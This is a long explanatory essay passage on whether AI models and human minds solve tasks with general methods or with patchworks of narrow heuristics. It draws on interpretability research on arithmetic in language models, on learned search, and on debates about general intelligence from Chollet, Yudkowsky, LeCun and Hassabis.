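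Larger boards are harder for Taufeeque and colleagues' network, which was trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The researchers got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which let it keep longer routes stable. The network's method could therefore handle the larger board, but training had tuned it to the short routes of small boards. The maze network that learned to fill dead ends was similarly fitted to its training puzzles.

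*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a transformer trained to produce a move for any position, without search, can combine what it has learned in unfamiliar positions. However, new positions under the usual rules are an easier test than new rules, and Cruz suggests trying slightly modified versions of chess.

Both networks may have trouble with new rules. Wentworth's definition of search requires a separate process that can accept a fairly broad range of problems. In the Sokoban network, the weights that extend a plan also encode how a push moves a box, so the planner and the world model are partly the same thing. If the rules allowed the player to pull boxes, the network could not simply pass the new rule to its planner, and those weights would probably have to change. Leela has a similar limitation, because its designers built the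 ordinary moves of the pieces into how it represents the board.

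## Language models trained on text

A chess or Sokoban network learns one set of rules, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text on almost every subject. These prediction tasks vary widely in how much they share. Recipes and tax guides follow the same grammar, but the birthdays of two strangers are unrelated, so a model has to store both to predict both correctly. For arithmetic, a model could learn the few rules that generate every sum or memorise common sums one by one.

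N-gram rules, which predict the next token from the few tokens before it, account for much of this prediction. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) reports that sets of these rules match a transformer's top prediction up to 79% of the time on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

Developers then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people prefer or that pass a program's checks, such as correct calculations and working code. These tasks may have more in common than their subjects suggest, because splitting a problem into parts, checking a step and starting again after a mistake are useful in both geometry and debugging.

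Arithmetic is a good test of the compression argument because storing the answers would take little space. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and a table of the answers takes about 76,000 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter measured for random data, the table would need about 21,000 parameters, a negligible part of a model with 8 billion. A length limit would therefore not rule out the table, so if a model adds in some other way, something other than the limit must explain why.

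### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models do arithmetic. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the activations of one part at a time with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17. They counted a part as important if this made the correct answer less likely. In Llama3-8B, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the correct answer.

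Within those parts, about 200 neurons per layer accounted for most of the model's performance on arithmetic. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron promotes many wrong answers, but several neurons promote the right answer at once. For example, if one neuron promotes 150 to 180, another promotes 140 to 160 and a third promotes numbers ending in 8, then 158 is the only number that all three promote.

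Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable rule. To test how these neurons affected the answers, they silenced the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on problems covered by the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The remaining rules still supported the right answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

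This is a patchwork of rules, but not a lookup table, since each rule covers many problems. About 45% of the important neurons for each of the four operations were unique to that operation, and the rest also served at least one other.

### Addition on several clocks

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. The models represent a number *a* approximately by its position on a line and on four circles:

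*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …] for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

These nine values describe a shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix. Positions on the circle with *T* = 10 repeat every ten steps, so a number's position on that circle gives its last digit. Adding is then like turning the hands of several clocks. For 36 + 59, the hand on the ten-step clock starts at 6 and moves nine steps to 5, while the hand on the hundred-step clock moves from 36 to 95.

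To test this, they ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with the nine-value helix description of a different number. This raised the score of the new answer 86% as much as copying the complete activations did. A polynomial description with the same number of terms reached only 37%. The helix reached 95% for subtracting 23 but only 66% for multiplying by 1.5, where a general-purpose summary of the activations did better. The operations therefore share a way of representing numbers, although some probably use additional information.

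The two accounts are largely compatible. A neuron that responds to even sums looks like a heuristic when studied alone, but together with a neuron for odd sums it forms a two-step clock. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as one part of a larger mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clocks may be one method among several, and they could not isolate the calculation that rotates them. They found that removing the helix from the activations harmed performance about as much as removing the entire activations. However, a neuron that detects a range of numbers could also use the helix, so this result does not show how much the model relies on the clocks.

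### One adder for months, weekdays and hours

The compression argument is about reuse across tasks, and Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a clear example in Llama-3.1-8B, described in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It represents the months in a circle but does not find the answer by moving around that circle.

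The researchers copied part of the model's activations from the month question into an unrelated sum. In more than 60% of these trials, the model answered with the hidden total, such as 14, or with that total plus 100. Even when the model got a month question wrong, the hidden total was right 63% of the time, so the model could often add correctly and then fail to convert the result into a month.

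Most of the addition happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their layer. Silencing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Apart from one outlier, every neuron that Feucht and colleagues selected for months (16), weekdays (15) or hours (26) was among the 28. Four separate adders of these sizes, for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, would need 85 neurons. This comparison excludes the resources needed to convert months to numbers and back, which they did not measure.

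*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of this research by Goodfire, where much of it was done, attributes the reuse to the model's limited number of parameters. The experiment did not test this compression argument, and it seems unlikely that a model of this size would be short of a few dozen neurons. The neural race described by Saxe and colleagues is at least as plausible an explanation. An adder that helps with sums, dates and timetables receives a training signal from all of them, so it would develop faster than an adder used only for months.

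Shared components can also be collections of narrow methods. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer, and another works out the last digit from a stored fact about numbers ending in 6 and 9. The model uses the same circuits in unrelated contexts where nobody has asked for a sum. Many tasks can therefore share a small lookup table, so finding that they share a component does not show whether it follows a general rule.

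### Fractured representations

Other researchers expect such reuse to be the exception. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured if the network has several separate mechanisms where it could have one, and entangled if changing one behaviour disturbs others that should be independent.

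Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones to vary, and one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same layout, starting from new random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. In the bred network, the same neurons produce both sides of the face, and changing a single weight can open the mouth while keeping the face symmetrical. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the last layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture.

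The bred network's ancestors produced symmetrical images long before they produced skulls, so later features could build on that symmetry. The order of learning may therefore affect whether a network reuses its parts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a language model trained on calculus before it has mastered arithmetic may develop separate arithmetic heuristics for calculus.

The skull experiment is good evidence that identical behaviour can have very different causes, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because the trained network had only one picture to learn and nothing forced it to be compact. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen with two, four or eight skulls, or with trillions. The network might start to represent symmetry once for all of them, or it might accumulate more fragments. The first outcome is plausible because the small networks switched from storing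 tasks to using a general method as their training tasks became more varied, but nobody has run the skull experiment at that scale.

Kumar and colleagues also give the example of GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals, in three trials out of three. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. The improvement could be due to a single adding procedure or to better coverage of the training data, and the answers alone cannot show which. Llama's adder shows that a language model can use one procedure for superficially different things, at least for months, weekdays and hours.

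In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that fragmentation is the default because many solutions fit the data and training puts little pressure on the network to unify them once predictions are good enough. Unified solutions typically require a strong preference for simplicity and a regularity that the network can discover. Both conditions correspond to gaps in the compression argument. Freeborn's claim that training usually finds fragmented solutions first is less well supported, since the small transformers that predicted words from many topics learned a general rule first and specialised later.

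### Measuring reuse

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how common reuse is, which individual cases like the adder do not show. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, working out which person a sentence refers to, and school science questions. For each example, they selected the 10% of the model's parts that seemed to matter most, and they defined a task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of its examples. They did this once for large components (attention heads and the blocks of neurons between them) and once for single neurons.

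| | Large components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's selected parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The model appears to use the same large components for every task, but unrelated tasks share almost no neurons. This is probably because a block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without using the same neurons. Li and Subramani conclude that tasks can share components without sharing an algorithm.

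Different examples of the same task mostly rely on different neurons, as one would expect if each example triggers its own selection from a bag of heuristics. Llama's 28 neurons do not contradict this pattern, because months, weekdays and hours all require addition. Reuse of neurons seems to depend on whether tasks need the same calculation, which is consistent with the weak no-free-lunch objection.

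The measured overlap between circuits depends heavily on the method. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with another way of scoring components, and the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.56 for circuits that a single method found for two different tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66 for the connections used in variants of the same task. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compared the circuits for 200 examples of factual recall in GPT-2 Large and found that they overlapped much more than random sets of components. None of these numbers directly measures the share of a model that does general work.

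### Languages and rhymes

Translation offers a more natural test, because two languages can express the same idea with no words in common. Claude might contain a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude", as Anthropic puts it, or one core that it uses for all languages. Anthropic's researchers found internal features that respond to the same concept in English, French and Chinese. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that shared circuits form even when no language dominates the training text, so translating everything into English does not fully explain them.

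Lindsey and colleagues also found that a larger model shares a greater proportion of its features between languages than a smaller one does. This counts against the version of the compression argument that relies on a length limit. If limited space caused the sharing, a larger model should share less, because it has more room for duplicates. Training must favour shared features for some other reason, perhaps because text in every language helps to train them.

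Their study of rhyming found behaviour closer to search. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for "rabbit" before it began the second line, then ended that line with the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line towards a different rhyme. So a model trained to predict one token at a time can choose a line's final word in advance and write towards it. Choosing from a few familiar rhymes is still a modest form of planning, though, and a stored list of rhyming words could supply the candidates.

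### Lookup tables with better entries

A bolder patchwork account, from 2026, describes a language model as a giant lookup table whose entries are shallow circuits instead of answers. Each circuit is a short procedure that can use the output of another. A vast number of them overlap in the same neurons, and a quick parallel process selects which to run. This would explain how a model could be very capable without behaving like a relentless optimiser, since no central planner would pursue a goal across all its tasks. It would also explain why models often try one strategy after another and seem to learn little from the details of each failure.

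However, the account can't predict that a model will fail at something unless it limits how the procedures combine. If they can be combined freely, the whole system may be able to plan even though no single procedure can. Engineers build entire computers from logic gates, each of which is as shallow as a circuit can be. People also make most decisions by habit and can still plan a journey.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished draft essay, proposes a more testable version. It holds that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. How rare a task is in the training data should then predict success better for language models than for people. The essay's example is "chmess", which is chess with slightly different rules. A typical person might be a little worse at chmess than at chess, whereas a typical language model should be far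 worse.

The essay gives no test results. A fair test would have people and models attempt all of the same tasks, and would need many tasks, rated separately for rarity and difficulty. It would also need a measure of similarity chosen in advance. Otherwise, one could explain any success by finding a similar task in the training data afterwards.

The essay also tries to explain why models fail more often at tasks that take people a long time. Longer tasks have more steps, so they are more likely to include a rare one. If 2% of steps are rare enough that a model fails at them, it should complete 82% of ten-step tasks but only 13% of hundred-step tasks. However, a model with a perfectly general method that slips at random on 2% of steps would have the same completion rates, so the effect of length does not support one explanation over the other.

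### New problems from old parts

When a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, or learns to play a game whose rules it has never seen, it cannot have copied the solution from its training text. Success on a new problem therefore rules out a plain lookup table of that text, whatever the table's size.

A language model could still be a patchwork of separate methods that it combines. Suppose a model stores 1,000 methods of 2,000 bits each, for a total of 2 million bits. If a problem takes five methods in sequence, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences, and almost none could have appeared in training. The model could therefore solve many new problems without learning a new method. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* allows for this, since it predicts that models will succeed at a rare task that splits into common ones. Its example is a request to multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital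 of Bolivia.

Such a patchwork needs more common structure than a list of solutions. Each method has to produce its result in a form that the next can use. When Meng and colleagues gave every image its own convention for the same information, reuse almost disappeared. The model also needs a way to choose a sequence of methods, because trying 10¹⁵ sequences blindly would take far too long. A general planner could make that choice, but so could a large set of associations between kinds of problem and the methods that usually work on them.

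A language model that proves a new result by joining two well-known techniques may have done so using only stored methods and a good guess about which to use. If the proof needs a long chain of unfamiliar steps, it is stronger evidence that the model has a method for finding such chains. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the steps with the training data, because both can produce a new result.

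### Search in written reasoning

A language model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in a single pass through its layers. GPT-J, for example, uses the same 28 layers for every question, however hard. Computational Complexity (2025), a blog about the theory of computation, likens neural networks to constant-depth circuits. It would be very surprising if such circuits could solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in reasonable time, though the blog adds that progress in AI has shown them to be far more powerful than expected.

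Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit on depth. Each new token becomes part of the input, so the next pass can start from the result of the last. In a model like GPT-J, which has 28 layers, a thousand written tokens allow up to 28,000 layers of sequential calculation. Later passes can also read internal activations from earlier positions, but a result that first appears in layer 20 is available only from layer 21 onwards. Writing the result as a token makes it available from the first layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so passing on a complicated result may take many tokens.

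Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers that add up to 50 and have a product of 609. It might write that 20 × 30 is 600, which is too low, and that 22 × 28 is 616, which is too high. It then tries 21 × 29 and gets 609. Each forward pass does a small job, such as multiplying, comparing the product with the target or proposing another pair, and no single pass searches for the answer. The process as a whole is search, because it uses the written text as memory to generate candidates and select among them by a criterion while the policy runs.

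Written reasoning weakens one objection to learned search. *Searching for Search* pointed out that if a search uses a subroutine at ten different layers, a transformer must store it ten times. A model that reasons in writing runs the same layers again for every token, so one copy is enough. Reinforcement learning can then reward whole chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer, including the steps that check and correct earlier ones. The individual steps may still be heuristics, and the shared structure may be little more than a pattern of proposing, checking and revising.

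Written steps can look like a search, though, without having played any part in selecting the answer. A comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about its interpretability research, compares the rhyming result with a maths example in which Claude settled on an answer and then worked out steps that led to it.

Editing the text could help separate these cases. In the example with two numbers, a researcher could change the note after the second attempt from "too high" to "too low" and let the model continue. If the model is using the record to search, its next pair should move in the opposite direction. If it is running through stored strategies or has already chosen its answer, the change should make little difference.

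## Human minds and the tasks the natural world sets

Language models learn from text written by people, and much of it concerns tasks people face in the natural world, such as finding food, judging the weather and moving heavy things. The same physical laws govern all these tasks, but the compression argument works only if the tasks also have so much in common that shared machinery saves more space than it takes up. Human minds are the best-studied test of this condition.

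### What physical laws make common

A million-pixel greyscale image can take 256^1,000,000 forms. A table of the probability that each one shows a cat would have far more entries than the universe has atoms, yet networks with a few million parameters tell cats from dogs quite well. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, attribute this partly to physics, arguing that nature produces only a tiny fraction of all conceivable datasets and that small networks happen to be good at much the same fraction.

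Physical interactions are usually low-order, involving only a few quantities at a time. They are also local, since things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, and often symmetric, since the same rule applies in different places and at different times. Suppose a microphone records air pressure at 1,000 moments. If readings interact only in pairs, 501,501 numbers are enough to describe the probability of every possible recording. If only neighbouring readings interact, a few thousand are enough. If the same rule also applies at every moment, which is the clearest case of shared structure, the total falls to three.

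Complicated things in nature also form in steps, and a deep network can undo those steps one at a time. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2²⁰ neurons, or about a million, to multiply 20 numbers. A deeper network can do it with 76 neurons, using 19 copies of a four-neuron circuit in sequence. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on deep learning, names locality and compositionality (building wholes from parts) as the two key principles.

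Photographs show some of this regularity. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) discusses pictures of trees, rocks and a stream that two researchers took in a New Jersey park. Nearby points in natural images usually have similar brightness, with abrupt changes at the edges of objects, and the statistics look the same at different scales. A mechanism that finds edges is therefore useful for both pebbles and cliffs. Batterman and Woodward argue that neural networks succeed on images because of such regularities and do less well on tables of data that lack them. The difference is one of degree, since the small convolutional networks that Goldblum and colleagues trained on tables still predicted well.

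### What the laws leave to be learned

Data from a physical process may not contain a usable pattern. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick acknowledge that even a simple system can look complicated to an observer who sees only some of its variables, or sees them scrambled. Encryption is the extreme case. A computer encrypting a message obeys the same local laws as a stream running over rocks, but its designers want the output to look random.

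Shared physical laws also leave most particular facts open. The standard model of particle physics has 32 parameters, which in principle determine the probability of every possible image of a galaxy, but a single image contains far more information than 32 numbers. Similarly, the same chemistry makes one berry poisonous and another safe, but foragers still have to learn which is which. Even if they knew the laws of physics, they could not use them to work out the answer before they needed to eat.

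Suppose someone needs 1,000 bits of local knowledge for each of 100 habitats. A general understanding of plants and seasons takes 5,000 bits and reduces the local knowledge needed for each habitat to 900 bits. The total falls from 100,000 bits to 95,000, but about 95% of the shorter policy is still local knowledge. A length limit between the two totals would exclude a policy made entirely of local knowledge but allow one made mostly of it.

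Whether a task has exploitable structure also depends on the question. *Why and When Can Deep—but Not Shallow—Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) makes this point about images. Deciding whether a photograph shows a dog is a structured task, but working out what number an archive happened to assign to it is not. The paper also suggests that some of the apparent locality of tasks may come from the brain, whose wiring forces it to use local methods that are good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution. If so, people may overestimate how much the world's tasks have in common, because they rarely notice the tasks their minds handle badly.

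Physics may have helped evolution find such methods. In the toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, selection achieved nothing because the population began with every possible function in equal numbers. They think functions that simple circuits can compute were more common from the beginning in real evolution, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

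François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the no-free-lunch theorem against the idea of general intelligence in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that because no method beats chance across all possible problems, intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He considered human intelligence specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and doubted that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body.

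The no-free-lunch theorem describes a *maximum-entropy* environment, in which every sequence of observations is equally likely. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argues that the real world is far more orderly and that some methods are plainly more general than others in it.

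His example is predicting coin flips. The narrowest rule always gives heads a 73% chance. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, so it can learn any bias. A person can spot a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. Solomonoff induction, the idealised predictor that favours short programs, would eventually learn any pattern that a short program can generate.

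This extra generality does little harm when there is no pattern to find. One can score a predictor by the number of bits needed to record the results with its help. Compared with a rule that always gives heads a 50% chance, Laplace's rule needs about 5 more bits for 1,000 flips with 500 heads, and about 154 fewer for 1,000 flips with 730 heads.

The reply is a good answer to Chollet's claim that the theorem rules out general intelligence, but it does not show that a general predictor has one mechanism inside. Laplace's rule gives exactly the same predictions as a collection of fixed rules, one for every possible bias of the coin, in which each rule gains influence when it predicts correctly. Laplace's formula is much shorter than a list of those rules, but you couldn't tell from a predictor's bets on coins which of the two it contained.

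Yudkowsky also distinguishes a specialised starting point from an inability to learn. The part of the brain that controls movement might resemble the fixed 73% rule, or it might resemble Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. Both begin by predicting heads with a probability of 73%. If the true rate is 7%, the second rule's prediction will fall to about 13% after 1,000 flips, while the first rule's will stay at 73%. Even if the motor system were like the fixed rule, people could use the rest of their minds to learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

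By the time of *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet accepted that the tasks relevant to our universe are not uniformly distributed. He still called human intelligence specialised, now citing evidence from psychology. People are very good at finding a short tour of a small set of points on a page, but when asked for the longest tour, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are excellent at navigating in two dimensions, much worse in three, and practically helpless in four.

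We learn more about human minds from these findings than from the theorem. A search that accepted any scoring rule could switch from finding short tours to finding long ones by reversing the sign of the score, so people probably don't use such a search to find short tours. But people can solve the longest-tour problem by writing a program, which suggests that they also have slower and broader methods.

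### Compact or ensemble?

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a 2022 essay on LessWrong, sets out two hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that a single method, not assembled from narrower ones, can efficiently solve the problems that the real world presents. The ensemble hypothesis is that efficient general problem-solving requires many narrow methods and a way to select, generate and combine them. "Compact" here means undivided, not short to describe, because a short program could still generate a large ensemble.

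The essay favours the ensemble hypothesis because of how the human brain works. Damage to one region can leave people able to recognise objects but not faces, and a much rarer condition does the reverse. Experience also narrows perception. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces.

The cases of brain damage are good evidence that recognising faces depends on something that recognising objects does not, but the two abilities could still share a great deal. In the recurrent networks that Driscoll and colleagues studied, silencing one group of units impaired some tasks and spared others, even though those tasks shared other parts. The change in babies is also what we would expect from a flexible learner that sees mostly human faces. The essay itself reports evidence of such flexibility. In people born blind,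 the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille.

The essay claims that the less exploitable structure a set of problems has, the more a good general problem-solver will look like an ensemble. It tentatively concludes that if humans are ensembles, the world may not have enough exploitable structure for problem-solvers to escape the no-free-lunch theorems completely. It grants that evolution may instead have simply started with an ensemble and had no way to change course.

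A commenter objected by imagining two landscapes in which height represents success. One has a broad hill covered in random bumps. The best policy there is simple (head for the top of the hill), but the bumps limit how much it gains. The other is a nearly flat plain with a hundred tall, isolated spikes. Anyone who knows where the spikes are can do extremely well, so this landscape is highly exploitable, but each spike needs separate treatment. On a grid of a million points, listing the spikes takes up to about 2,000 bits. The best policy for the more exploitable landscape is therefore a patchwork. Defining exploitability as the advantage available to a short, undivided method would rescue the essay's claim, but would also make it true almost by definition.

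The same commenter described a third kind of mind, which has a general process for building specialised methods as it needs them. The essay's author replied that this was mostly what the ensemble hypothesis meant. But the commenter expected a better building process to help in many domains, while the author said it would mainly speed up learning new ones and would not improve predictions in domains already learned.

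This third option blurs the earlier distinction between a learner and a policy. The procedure that trained the image classifiers was separate from them, but a person's learning process is part of the person. A human policy therefore includes the process that turns observations into skills. If the same process builds skills for chess, cooking and carpentry, it is shared structure in the full sense, even if the skills have nothing in common.

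The length of the human genome sets a rough limit on how much mental machinery people can inherit. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, while an adult brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot list the connections one by one. Rules for growth and learning must supply most of the detail. But a tenth of the genome could still specify 600 separate mechanisms of a million bits each, so its length does not settle how many specialised mechanisms people inherit.

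### Many mechanisms or many bodies of knowledge?

The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think that people inherit a large number. In *Origins of Domain Specificity* (1994), they argue that natural selection favours separate mechanisms for separate problems, for three reasons:

- Success means different things in different domains. A good way to choose food is a bad way to choose a mate, and no single signal tells an animal that it has done well at both.
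- Nobody can learn some of the relevant facts in one lifetime. The genetic cost of having children with a sibling, for instance, shows up only across many families and generations.
- A mechanism with no built-in knowledge of a domain has too many possibilities to consider, and would still be considering them when it needed to act.

Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle about testing a rule. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over E and 7. Usually no more than about a quarter of people get this right. In another version, each card has a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the child. The two puzzles have the same logical form, and Cosmides attributed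 the difference in performance to a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats.

Later experiments weakened that explanation. In *Relevance Theory Explains the Selection Task* (1995), Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto found that people did much better on versions of the task without cheating when the wording brought different cases to mind.

The philosopher Richard Samuels (1998) gives a more basic reply in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*. Even if people need specialised help in each domain, that help could be knowledge. One general reasoning process could consult separate inherited bodies of information about food, family and cheating, just as a navigation device uses one route-finding procedure with the maps of many towns.

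Samuels's reply answers the problem of too many possibilities, because knowledge can narrow a search as well as a separate mechanism can. It is weaker against the first argument, since the stored knowledge would also have to include what counts as success in each domain. Both designs need the local knowledge, but separate mechanisms each need their own reasoning process, while Samuels's design shares one across domains. This difference matters little to the compression argument if the reasoning process is simple and most of the description length is in the stored knowledge.

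### Does practice transfer?

If people used the same machinery for many tasks, we might expect practice at one to help with others. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, 1980) describes a student who trained for more than 230 hours to repeat strings of digits. He went from 7 digits to 79, partly by treating groups of them as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about six. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, 2017) reviewed studies of chess, music and memory training, and found that apparent benefits to unrelated skills almost vanished when the comparison group also had something engaging to do.

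Schooling may be an exception. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, estimated that an extra year of school raises intelligence test scores by one to five points. But a year at school exercises many skills, so the gain could come from a broad improvement or from many small ones.

Scores on different mental tests correlate, and psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations *g*. *On the Measure of Intelligence* compares *g* to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, partly because both activities use the lungs, but this doesn't imply that a fit person could do every possible physical task.

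The correlations and the poor transfer are compatible if each skill relies on a part that is shared across skills and varies between people, and a part that is specific to that skill and built by practice. People with a better shared part would tend to do well on every test, while training in chess would mostly add knowledge of chess. A general process for building specialised skills would produce this pattern, but so would separate mechanisms that all depend on something like healthy brain tissue. Poor transfer is therefore evidence that much of what people learn is specific to one skill, but only weak evidence that they learn different skills through separate mechanisms.

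### LeCun, Hassabis and the meaning of "general"

The dispute became public again in December 2025, in an exchange that The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, saying that people play it badly because they lack the memory to explore enough lines of play.

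Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem means in practice that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns from. But he said the brain approximates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and that such a system could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He found it more impressive that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

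Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, develop LeCun's side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They reply to Hassabis that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, people with finite memory and time can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Humans can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, but the same is true of every physical system. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick calculate that writing down a typical yes/no function of more than 260 yes/no inputs would take more bits than the universe has atoms. Measured by the fraction of possible functions it can handle, a human is as specialised as an octopus or a thermostat, so we cannot use this measure to judge whether human competence is broad or narrow among the tasks that occur.

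Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has a similar weakness. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can carry out any program, given the instructions, but finding the right program is harder. If a task has a billion possible inputs and no pattern in its answers, "enough data" means all billion answers, and a lookup table with enough memory could learn the task just as well. The ability to learn anything eventually is therefore not evidence of shared machinery that makes learning fast. The invention of chess is better evidence of breadth, because evolution cannot have prepared anyone specifically for chess.

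Poor human chess doesn't settle whether human minds are general either. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that ordinary computers now play far better than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, so people fall well short of what is possible on a real task. But LeCun himself attributed this to a shortage of memory, and a perfectly general search program would also play badly if it ran out of memory after a few moves.

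A stronger argument against general intelligence would need a different theorem, such as one showing that performing well in most environments is very hard. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, another LessWrong post, raises this possibility, which would matter far more than the impossibility of performing well in all environments. Neither side of the 2025 exchange offered such a theorem, and anyone trying to prove it would first have to decide which environments to count.

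Goldfeder and colleagues' best argument in the 2026 paper is that a system which spreads finite energy over endless tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist should beat it. This assumes that effort spent on one task does little for the others. Suppose a system has 1,000 units of effort for 100 tasks. If the tasks share nothing, each receives 10 units, while a specialist can devote all 1,000 to one task. If the system can usefully spend 500 units on something that serves every task, and splits the rest evenly, each task benefits from 505 units. This reduces the specialist's advantage from a factor of 100 to about two.

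Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but warn of *negative transfer* when the tasks compete for capacity. They cite language models that send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters as a sign that breadth requires internal specialisation. Such models usually also pass every query through common layers, so they are evidence for a mixture of shared and specialised structure.

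The paper's recommendations are less specialised than its title suggests. It proposes judging AI systems by how quickly they learn useful new tasks, and predicts that progress will come from generic knowledge, world models for planning, and a variety of modules. Such a system would use common machinery to learn separate skills, much like the third kind of mind in the 2022 discussion. Hassabis could accept most of this description and call the system general.

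The paper also draws on ecology, where a generalist organism carries traits for several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. The comparison works better for bodies than for minds. An animal with thick fur still has it in the desert. People moved into deserts and the Arctic largely by learning how to live there, and someone who grows up in the desert doesn't have to put effort into learning to build a snow shelter.
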